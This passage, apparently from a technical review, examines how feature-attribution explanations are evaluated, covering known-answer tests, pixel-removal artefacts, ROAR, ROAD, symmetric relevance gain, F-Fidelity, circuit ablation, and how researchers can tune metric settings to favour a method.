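Oikarinen and colleagues followed this procedure. Several of their metrics need a threshold for deciding which responses count as active, such as the top 5%. They chose each metric's best threshold on a random 5% of the neurons with known functions and reported results for the remaining 95%.

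Their tests also revealed a problem with a common sampling method. To save computation, some researchers evaluate a description on a sample in which half the inputs are those that activate the neuron most and half are random. Pearson correlation passes both tests with ordinary random sampling, but with this mixed sample its score falls for only 60% of neurons in the extra-labels test. The sample had only 25 random inputs, so if a concept appears in one input in a thousand, doubling its labels has only about a 2.5% chance of adding a wrong label to any of them, and the score usually cannot change.

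Zaman and Srivastava tested continuous versions of the four metrics that alter a model's reasoning. The original versions record only whether the answer changed, while the continuous ones measure the change in probability. On fact-checking with Qwen, switching to the continuous version raised the diagnosticity of Early Answering from 0.030 to 0.752 and that of Adding Mistakes from 0.074 to 0.493. They conclude that continuous scores are better, which is convincing for Early Answering. But 0.493 is no better than chance, so the continuous version of Adding Mistakes may only have broken ties at random. Anyone using diagnosticity to choose between a coarse and a fine score should report ties separately.

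With few known cases, luck can account for much of the winning setting's lead. This could apply to the 12 settings of Faithfulness Correlation that Hedström and colleagues compared. With 200 pairs, the measured score of a setting with a true diagnosticity of 0.75 will typically be off by about 0.03. If a researcher tries 12 such settings and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 0.80. Settings tested on the same pairs tend to share errors, which reduces this effect.

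### Whether the result carries over to a real network

The main objection to these tests is that the constructed model may not work like the real one. In their stability study, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues agree that passing a simple test does not show that a metric works on real models, but they hold that a metric that fails in a simple case can't be reliable in a complex one.

That second claim would hold if a decision tree were a simpler version of a neural network, but the two work differently. The trees in the experiments rely on single pixels scattered over the whole picture, while convolutional networks respond to local patterns. A tree's output also stays constant until a pixel crosses a threshold, and then jumps. A metric that removes a large patch at a time may therefore work badly on such a tree but well on a network that recognises shapes. If a metric fails on the tree, it is worth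 finding out why, but the failure counts against using the metric on a network only if the same cause is present there.

Planting the answer in the data has a similar weakness. Dembinsky and colleagues describe synthetic datasets whose designers fix the relationship between features and labels, for example by calculating the labels from some columns of a table. A network trained on this data may still learn another rule. If every bird of one species has a red beak and short wings, the network can identify the species from the beak alone. A faithful explanation would then name only the beak and score poorly against an answer key that lists both features.

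One reply is to check what the trained network relies on and build the answer key from that. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, start from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. The importance of a part is the change in the network's output when the researcher removes it:

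$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $S_j$ is the part and $x \setminus S_j$ is the picture without it. They extend this to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and use it to evaluate nine explanation methods. They argue that because they generate the data themselves, they can remove a part without the artefacts left by overwriting pixels in a photograph. One could also use the same answer key to test a metric, by checking whether it gives better scores to explanations closer to $g$.

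This solves the problem of the unused feature, because a part the network ignores gets an importance of 0. But occlusion and the Faithfulness Estimate use the same formula, so they will match the key by construction if they remove the same parts in the same way. The key can also miss features that can substitute for each other. If either the beak or the wings would be enough for the network, removing just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of 0.

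Researchers can also vary the construction and check whether the same metric still performs best. The evidence so far is discouraging. Changing the background separated two faithfulness metrics that had been level on the decision tree, and Filler Tokens went from mostly right to mostly wrong between two language models. Its diagnosticity on fact-checking even differed between versions of one model, at 0.824 for the basic 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.299 for the version of the same size trained to follow instructions. Paraphrasing was steadier, with the highest diagnosticity of the four metrics that Zaman and Srivastava tested on three sizes of instruction-trained Qwen, at every size and on both fact-checking and object counting.

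Editing the real model, as Zaman and Srivastava do, comes closest to answering the objection because the test runs on the network the researcher wants to explain. The test still depends on the kind of edit. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt, and found correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the metrics' scores under the two techniques. They take this as evidence that the choice of technique matters little.

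Those correlations come largely from Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits, which score near 0 under both techniques. Recalculated from the published scores, the fact-checking correlation is 0.91 with all eight measurements and −0.37 without those two. The two best metrics under one technique do no better than chance under the other: Filler Tokens falls from 0.824 to 0.459 and Early Answering from 0.752 to 0.484. Filler Tokens also falls to 0.475 when the edited models write their own explanations, although Zaman and Srivastava found that on some tasks these explanations often fail to mention the edit.

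Researchers know what the last-layer neurons of a classifier stand for, so they can use those neurons to choose a threshold. But they usually want descriptions of neurons further inside the network, and the threshold may be wrong for neurons that respond much more or less often. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the threshold on known neurons that respond about as often as the unknown ones.

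## Choosing settings that avoid artefacts of feature removal

Researchers can judge a setting by its results on constructed cases, as in known-answer tests, or they can examine the removal step itself. Overwriting pixels can change a score for reasons unrelated to the explanation, and researchers who understand how this happens can choose settings that reduce or correct for the effect.

Researchers have found that removing features distorts results in two main ways. The network's output may change because the altered image is unusual, and the shape of the removed region may itself reveal the class.

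### How much of the drop comes from strangeness

A photograph with scattered pixels replaced by grey is out of distribution, because nothing in the network's training data looked like it. The network's score may fall for that reason alone, even if the removed pixels didn't matter.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Lost information about the class can therefore explain at most about 13 points of the 76-point drop. The rest comes from how the original network responds to altered photographs.

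Artefacts of feature removal can distort comparisons between explanation methods because they may not lower every method's curve equally. Some heatmaps select scattered pixels and others select one compact region, and removing them can affect a network differently. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random noise as a control in a comparison of explanation methods. It concluded that both the loss of information and the strangeness of isolated pixels contribute to the drop.

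### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues propose to remove the strangeness by retraining. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows.

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set and measure its accuracy on the matching test set. Do this five times and average the results.
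4. Compare the explanation methods. The better one makes accuracy fall faster.

The network should receive the same kind of image in training and in testing. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals) all seemed to find important pixels without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than a random order at every removal level on three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute heatmaps for 15 noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the heatmaps, while VarGrad takes their variance.

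ROAR takes a lot of compute. The full study covered 18 explanation methods, five removal levels and three datasets, and ran each combination twice, once removing the top pixels and once keeping them. That made 540 altered datasets and, with five trainings each, 2,700 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied ROAR to eight methods with three trainings per removal level, and reported results only for CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have needed too much retraining.

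### A retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the heatmaps. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, either the original network did not use those pixels or other pixels carry the same information.

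The earlier example of a network that recognises birds by the branches they sit on shows why that last possibility matters. With a faithful heatmap, ROAR removes the branches from every image. The new network learns to recognise the birds themselves, so accuracy stays high and the heatmap gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR indicates how well an explanation method finds the dataset's key features, whereas the ordinary deletion test measures a particular model.

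The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR contains the same problem. Each example has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. The value of feature $i$ is

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four features have a nonzero weight $a_i$, $\eta$ is noise that all 16 features share with different weights $d_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is separate noise in each feature. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without label information first, which they regard as the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if those features were important, but with ROAR it held until all 12 were gone. They take this as evidence that ROAR is right and the ordinary test is wrong.

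The formula suggests another reading, which is that a least-squares model uses the 12 other features to estimate and subtract the shared noise, because that noise is much stronger than the signal. Removing these features leaves the noise in the output. The original model therefore depends on them, and the ordinary deletion test detects this. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so under ROAR the other 12 are unnecessary. Both results are correct, but only the ordinary test describes the model being explained.

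ROAR is therefore a reasonable choice for finding out which features of a dataset are useful for a task, but its scores are only indirect evidence of how well an explanation describes a particular trained network.

### What the shape of the removed region reveals

Retraining also makes the second distortion worse. If a heatmap follows the outline of a bird, removing the top-ranked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) refer to this as class information leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

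They describe it using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known, and it offsets the second term if the fill hides the mask.

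Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, with both equally likely. The answer carries one bit of information. A perfect heatmap marks the object, and removing the object leaves only background.

With a black fill on a lighter background, the hole is visible. The background provides no information about the answer, the mask provides one bit, and knowing the mask adds nothing once the image is known, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A retrained network can therefore answer perfectly, and ROAR gives the perfect heatmap the worst possible score. With a fill that hides the hole completely, the mask adds one bit to what the image shows, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits and accuracy falls to chance, as it should.

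Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal about the class by training a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. This leak may explain part of ROAR's most surprising result, because it worsens the scores of real explanation methods but not the score of a random order, whose masks contain no information about the class.

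*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) identifies a related bias towards blurry masks. It finds that processing such as blurring can often improve a heatmap's ROAR score, even though it uses neither the network nor the data and so cannot add information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect on CIFAR-10, where two methods with smoother heatmaps did slightly better on ROAR than its own method until its heatmaps were smoothed too, which brought the results level.

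Song and colleagues conclude that a higher ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence of more information about the model. This is correct, but it doesn't prove that the higher score is wrong. Blurring could improve a noisy heatmap without adding information, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature. A user comparing a sharp method with a smooth one should blur the sharp method's heatmaps and score them again. If the smooth method's lead disappears, it was probably due to smoothness.

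### ROAD

Rong and colleagues' correction, Remove and Debias (ROAD), keeps the original network and changes the values that replace removed pixels. They consider a fill good if the replaced pixels can't be identified, and they test this by training a small network to find them. When the fill is a constant value, this network makes almost no mistakes.

ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. For example, if the direct neighbours have brightness 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 and the diagonal ones 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the new value is 2.0/6 + 1.8/12 ≈ 0.48. When some neighbours are missing too, each missing pixel contributes one equation, and ROAD solves the equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to detect exact averages.

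The table shows how this affects accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the pixels are selected using Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of each image. The original network classifies 84.5% of intact images correctly, and guessing would give 10%.

| Most relevant pixels removed | Constant fill, original network | Constant fill, retrained network | ROAD fill, original network | ROAD fill, retrained network |
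|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.1% | 74.9% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 14.7% | 75.0% | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 65.2% | 24.6% | 60.4% |

At 50% removal, replacing the constant fill with the ROAD fill shrinks the gap between the original and retrained networks from 60 points to 22. ROAD-filled images therefore seem much closer to those the original network was trained on, though still far from natural. The retrained network does worse with the ROAD fill than with the constant one, probably because the ROAD fill hides the mask. The ROAD-filled image can be computed from the constant-filled one, so it cannot contain more information.

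Rong and colleagues then checked whether removing the most relevant and the least relevant pixels first ranks eight explanation methods in the same order. They also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic fillings, and repeated the study on Food-101, a set of larger food photographs. The rank correlations between the two orders were:

| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, original network | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, original network |
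|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| ROAD | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| GAN | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the two removal orders rank explanation methods with no agreement until the ROAD fill is used, which raises the agreement to moderate. The ROAD fill also makes retraining largely unnecessary for ranking, because the rankings with and without retraining correlate at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

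ROAD is meant to work without retraining. In that setting, agreement on Food-101 fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves lie close together on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. This explanation is fair, but users of ROAD will often compare methods with similar curves. ROAD also produced no strong correlations in Duan and colleagues' four test cases, which suggests that its rankings may be unreliable.

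Hiding the mask is not enough to make a fill suitable. Of the three fills, the GAN's was the hardest to detect and so hid the mask best, but without retraining it gave the worst agreement between removal orders on both datasets. Rong and colleagues have good reasons to reject it. It can invent features that were not in the original picture, works badly when many pixels are missing, and needs its own tuning.

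Leakage also can't fully explain ROAD's success without retraining. The original network never trained on images with holes, so it couldn't have learned which holes go with which classes. The rise from 0.01 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 is more likely due to ROAD's images being less strange.

Agreement between removal orders is another form of consistency. A test that favoured smooth heatmaps in both orders would show perfect agreement, and Song and colleagues found the association between blur and good scores in ROAD as well. Disagreement does not prove a fault either, because the two orders test different parts of the heatmap. Rong and colleagues themselves say that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

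### Scoring a fill by random removal

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, offer a way to compare fills before computing any explanation. They divide the image into patches, replace the patches in random order, and record the network's probability for the original class. Their score is the area under this curve, averaged over random orders:

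$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{AUC}(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order, and the name stands for "reference out-of-model-scope". A high score means that the network still recognises the original content after features are removed in random order. Blücher and colleagues take this as a sign that the network can process the altered images reliably.

One study compared five ways to fill in the removed parts of an image: the mean colour, patches from a random training image, colours sampled from the same image, a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding colours, and a diffusion model that paints in realistic content. The choice of fill affected the score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. A researcher with limited time should therefore examine the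 fill first.

The diffusion model consistently scored highest. Patches from other training images scored poorly, even though each is a piece of a real photograph, because they don't match the rest of the picture. The mean colour scored poorly on one ResNet-50 but well on another. The second network had learned to ignore blank patches because its training included heavily altered images. A fill that looks unnatural to a person can therefore work well for a particular network, so the score has to be computed for each network.

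However, a high R-OMS score can mean either that the network copes well with missing information or that the fill has restored it. Putting the original pixels back would give the highest score of all, but would make the deletion curve flat for every explanation. A diffusion model can come close to this when it reconstructs a missing wing from the rest of the bird. Users therefore need to check separately that the fill removes what it is supposed to remove, for example by looking at some filled images.

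### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues next ranked standard explanation methods under 40 settings, made from the five fills, four patch counts and two networks. They used 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. Three of the methods show how complete the reversals can be:

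| Fill | Most relevant removed first | Least relevant removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from training images | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation, and each cell lists the methods from best to worst.

Blücher and colleagues sorted the settings by R-OMS score. Among high-scoring settings, removing the most relevant patches first gave fully consistent rankings. When the least relevant patches were removed first, settings with a medium score seemed to work best.

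They explain the difference by the room each test has to separate good methods from bad. If random removal gives an area of 0.2, an explanation that removes the most relevant patches first can lower it by at most 0.2, while one that removes the least relevant first can raise it by up to 0.8. At a random area of 0.9, the limits are 0.9 and 0.1. Adding the two improvements gives a measure whose limit is always 1, which they call the symmetric relevance gain:

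$$\text{SRG} = (\text{R-OMS} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most}}) + (\text{AUC}_{\text{least}} - \text{R-OMS}) = \text{AUC}_{\text{least}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most}}$$

The random baseline cancels out, leaving the area between the two curves, as in Samek and colleagues' early version of the test. Under this measure, the 40 settings produced only seven different rankings, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The measure needs two removal curves per explanation instead of one, but it works with a fast fill, whereas the diffusion model is very slow.

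This is the strongest result on consistency among the corrections, and it makes SRG a sensible default for a single overall ranking. However, SRG combines two tests, and one can dominate the total. When the fill confuses the network, most of the room for improvement is in the test that removes the least relevant patches first. The ranking may then be stable because it mostly reflects how well methods identify irrelevant patches. A user who only looks at the brightest part of a heatmap needs the test that removes the most relevant patches first, with a fill that the network can process.

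SRG also doesn't remove the advantage of sharing a fill. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, also need a fill. They scored 0.47 when they used the same fill as the metric and 0.40 with the worst alternative. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that 0.40 still beats every other kind of explanation they tested, the best of which, LRP, scored 0.35. But a shared fill can add 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 gap between those two scores, so the choice of fill could determine which of two closely matched methods scores higher.

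### What a realistic fill assumes

Realistic fills are most appealing for images in which artificial patches look especially out of place. For example, *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to fill gaps in microscope images of tissue, because the usual ways of covering a region often produce out-of-distribution samples and inaccurate evaluations.

Filling the removed region with a diffusion model makes the metric depend partly on that model's assumptions. If the region covers a tumour, the diffusion model could fill it with healthy tissue or more tumour, depending on its training data and the surrounding pixels. The classifier's output may fall in the first case and stay the same in the second, so the same heatmap for the same classifier could get different scores.

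Even with a perfect filling model, the metric can miss a feature that the network uses. In the two-feature model $f(a,b) = 2a + b$, suppose that $b$ is always three times $a$ in the training data. With $a = 1$, a realistic fill for $b$ is exactly 3, its original value. Removing $b$ therefore leaves the output unchanged, and the metric rates $b$ as irrelevant even though the model adds it directly to the output. A realistic fill measures what a feature contributes beyond what the other features already imply, whereas a fixed value measures how the model responds when that feature changes by itself, possibly to a combination that never occurs.

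### F-Fidelity

Like ROAR, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) trains on images with pixels removed, but it chooses those pixels at random instead of using an explanation. It fine-tunes one copy of the network, removing up to a share $\beta$ of each image. Because the masks are random, the copy cannot learn to associate their shapes with classes. The same copy can be used to evaluate every explanation method, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each.

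To score an explanation, they take its top $s$ features and remove a random fraction $\alpha$ of them, then measure the drop in the copy's accuracy. They limit the number removed to what the copy saw in fine-tuning. With $n$ features in total and a requested fraction $\alpha_0$,

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

For an image of 1,024 pixels with $\beta$ = 0.1, the limit is about 102 pixels. If the top 512 pixels are under test and the requested fraction is a half, the metric removes 102 pixels instead of 256, so $\alpha$ is 0.2. This is the same number of pixels as fine-tuning removes at the limit, but they all come from the top 512. That group therefore loses about 20% of its pixels, compared with an average of 10% in fine-tuning at the limit.

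Zheng and colleagues tested the metric on heatmaps whose correct ranking was known. They made six versions of a heatmap, with between 0% and 100% noise, and checked whether each metric ranked the less noisy versions higher. The table shows results for removing the most relevant pixels first, where −1 means the correct order and +1 means the exact reverse. GradCAM produces smooth, coarse heatmaps from a network's later layers. R-Fidelity removes a random fraction of the top features, as F-Fidelity does, but uses the original network.

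| Dataset and heatmap | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity is the best or equal best in every row. On CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR both rank the noisier GradCAM heatmaps higher. For ordinary removal, strangeness is a likely cause, since noise breaks up GradCAM's compact regions into scattered pixels, and Blücher and colleagues found that simple fills become less reliable as the patches get smaller. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's result to leakage and possible problems in training. ROAR's bias towards blurry masks also doesn't hold everywhere, since here it ranked noisy versions of a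 smooth heatmap higher.

The comparison with R-Fidelity suggests that removing only a random part of the top features accounts for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning and the limit on removal matter in just one of the four rows. A user who can't fine-tune the network could therefore start with R-Fidelity and check it on noisy copies of their own heatmaps.

Ordinary removal on the original network, with the least relevant pixels removed first, needs even less computation and did equally well in these image tests. With this order, all four metrics ranked the six versions perfectly in every row. But the pattern reversed on sensor readings from a boiler. Ordinary removal did nearly perfectly with the most relevant features first (−0.98) and poorly with the least relevant first (0.22, where +1 is correct for this order). F-Fidelity reached 0.86 with the least relevant first. The better removal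 order depends on the data, so both are worth testing.

The fine-tuned copy starts from the original network's weights, so it is closer to the original than ROAR's new networks are, but it can still rely on different features. If a network relies on a bird's beak, fine-tuning on images where the beak is sometimes missing tends to make it use the wings as well. Removing the beak then lowers the copy's accuracy less than it would lower the original's. Comparing the two networks' heatmaps on intact images would give some indication of how much fine-tuning has changed the network.

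Zheng and colleagues also propose using the metric to set $s$, the number of top features to test. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the score rises until $s$ reaches the size of the most influential group of features, and falls once $s$ exceeds both that size and $\beta n/\alpha_0$. The score therefore peaks at the group's size if the group has at least $\beta n/\alpha_0$ features. They assume that features fall into distinct groups, that features within a group have equal influence, and that the explanation ranks them correctly. The peak can therefore help decide how much of a trusted heatmap to show, but not which of several heatmaps to trust.

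### Switching off parts of a language model

The same problem occurs when the explanation concerns a model's internal parts. A circuit is a small set of components in a language model thought to perform a particular task. To test this, a researcher ablates, or switches off, the components outside the circuit and checks whether the model can still do the task. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts.

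*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that faithfulness scores for circuits are highly sensitive to small changes in the ablation method. Some choices of method have a clear answer. For example, if the researcher describes the circuit as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections rather than whole components. The choice between zero and mean ablation has no clear answer.

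In the paper's example, the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", it should answer "Anna". If every prompt used to compute the averages also calls for a name, the averages can still carry the information that a name comes next, so under mean ablation the circuit only has to select the right one. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit also has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

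The choice of ablation method also affects known-answer tests. Researchers sometimes evaluate automated circuit-finding tools by comparing their results with a circuit that people have already worked out. If those people used a different ablation method from the tool, the tool can score badly even when it correctly finds the circuit that its own method defines. Measuring how unusual each ablation is for the model would not settle which method to use, because the circuit has a different task under each one.

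## Reporting many settings instead of choosing one

The corrections in the previous section make some settings easier to defend than others, but several reasonable ones remain. Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that nobody can show which of these is correct, so researchers should score explanation methods under all of them and report how each method does overall.

Their main reason is that one setting can easily decide the result. They scored three explanation methods on MNIST digits by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The methods were layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), saliency (the size of the gradient) and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling combinations of features. The two columns differ only in what replaces the removed pixels.

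| Explanation method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP ranks last when the replacement is noise and first when it is blur. Both replacements are common in published work, so someone who wanted LRP to rank first could choose blur and cite earlier papers in support.

### Searching for a favourable setting

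Wickstrøm and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this freedom. Both search the feasible set, written $A^*$, which contains the settings a researcher could defend. Intra-manipulation looks for the setting $a$ that gives one explanation $e$ its best score under a metric $F$:

$$\max_{a \in A^*} F(f, x, e, a)$$

Inter-manipulation tries to improve one method's score relative to the others. If $e_m$ is the explanation from the favoured method and $e_{m'}$ are those from its rivals, the search solves

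$$\max_{a \in A^*} \left[ F(f, x, e_m, a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(f, x, e_{m'}, a) \right]$$

Both formulas are for metrics where a higher score is better, so the signs flip for the deletion curve. A manipulator can try every setting if the feasible set is small, or use an optimisation method if it is large.

The feasible set in the experiments has 18 settings, taken from common choices in the literature:

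- three group sizes (14, 28 or 56 pixels per step for the small images, and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet)
- three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a blurred copy of the image)
- normalisation of the attributions, either on or off.

The base setting uses uniform noise, a group size equal to the image width, and no normalisation. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for settings that favoured each method in turn. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first.

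| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base setting | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Tuned towards LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Tuned towards saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Tuned towards KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The evidence that LRP can go from first to last is fairly good, because it ends up about 6 points behind. The swap between saliency and KernelSHAP is less convincing, because it depends on gaps of about 0.4, measured on 500 images and published without a margin of error. Two of the three replacements are random noise, so new random draws might reverse the order.

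There was less room for manipulation on ImageNet, where saliency had the lowest area in the base setting and after all three searches. Tuning towards LRP moved LRP only from third place to second. Tuning towards KernelSHAP cut saliency's lead over KernelSHAP from 3.79 to 0.45, which could still help someone who wanted the two methods to look tied.

Some reversals would occur even if the three methods were equally good. If each setting ranked them at random and independently of the others, a given method would come first in at least one of 18 settings with probability

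$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{18} \approx 0.999$$

Real settings are correlated, so the true probability is lower. If only the choice among the three replacements mattered, the probability would be 1 − (2/3)³, or 0.70. Even then, a method's win under one setting is weak evidence for it if the researcher could choose the setting after seeing the results.

Researchers can also do this search without intending to deceive. One may switch from noise to blur because the first ranking looked odd, then stop when the expected method ranks first. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) describes metrics as open to both intentional and unintentional manipulation. *The Price of Freedom* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compares deliberate manipulation to an adversarial attack, in which a small, carefully chosen change has a large effect on the outcome. Its experiments show that such manipulation is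 possible but don't measure how often it happens.

### How much of the change is arithmetic

The published areas seem to grow with the number of steps, which exaggerates some of the effects. This is an inference from the MNIST results. A digit image has 784 pixels, so groups of 56, 28 and 14 pixels give 14, 28 and 56 recorded outputs, with 13, 27 and 55 intervals between them. Dividing the published areas by these numbers gives the network's average output along each curve:

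| MNIST comparison | Likely intervals | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned towards KernelSHAP | 13 | 12.07 → 0.93 | 9.72 → 0.75 | 11.53 → 0.89 |
| Base setting | 27 | 25.19 → 0.93 | 20.23 → 0.75 | 23.94 → 0.89 |
| Tuned towards saliency | 55 | 51.41 → 0.93 | 41.57 → 0.76 | 49.25 → 0.90 |

The averages barely differ, so these are probably the same test at three group sizes.

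This affects intra-manipulation because a search for the smallest area will tend to end up with the fewest steps. LRP's area on MNIST fell by 69%, from 25.20 to 7.86. If 7.86 comes from 14 recorded outputs, the average output fell by only 35%, from 0.93 to 0.60.

It also affects inter-manipulation. For the deletion curve, the search maximises the rivals' combined area minus the favoured method's area, so doubling every area doubles this difference. In the search that favoured saliency on MNIST, the difference rose from 28.90 to 59.09, although saliency's relative lead hardly changed. A more informative search would use average outputs and maximise the favoured method's lead over its strongest rival.

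The reversal between noise and blur survives this correction, since a change in scale affects all three methods equally and cannot reorder them.

### Mean Resilience Rank

To limit manipulation, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. A researcher ranks the $M$ explanation methods separately under each setting, from 0 for the lowest score to $M - 1$ for the highest, then divides the ranks by $M$ and averages them over the feasible set:

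$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|A^*|} \sum_{a_i \in A^*} \frac{R(S_F(a_i))}{M}$$

Here $S_F(a_i)$ is the list of scores under setting $a_i$, and $R$ turns the scores into ranks. For the deletion curve, a low value is good.

With only the two MNIST settings at the start of this section, saliency ranks 0 and 1. Its average rank is 0.5, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.17. LRP ranks 2 and 0, which gives 0.33, and KernelSHAP ranks 1 and 2, which gives 0.50. Saliency therefore has the best overall score, even though LRP ranks first under blur.

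Using ranks prevents one setting with large scores from dominating the average, and it removes the effect of the number of steps. But it also discards the size of the gaps between methods. In the X-ray setting tuned towards KernelSHAP, KernelSHAP's lead of 0.4 over saliency counts as much as saliency's lead of about 6.5 over LRP.

Wickstrøm and colleagues report these results for all 18 settings:

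| Explanation method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

They conclude that LRP does best across datasets, closely followed by KernelSHAP, and that saliency consistently ranks lower.

Several of these figures can't be right. In every setting the three ranks contribute 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so each column should add up to 1, apart from rounding. The PneumoniaMNIST column adds up to 0.91, and LRP's value there should probably be about 0.30. The published standard deviation for LRP on ImageNet is 0.00, which would mean it had the same rank in every setting, but then its average would be 0, 0.33 or 0.67, not 0.26. On FashionMNIST, LRP's figures imply that it always came second, yet it came third in the setting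 that favoured saliency.

Saliency's poor rank on ImageNet is also hard to reconcile with the manipulation results, where it had the lowest area in all four comparisons. It could have done badly in other settings, but then we might expect the searches for settings that favored its rivals to have found one. Until someone recomputes these ranks from the raw scores, they are no reason to prefer LRP.

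### The feasible set is also a choice

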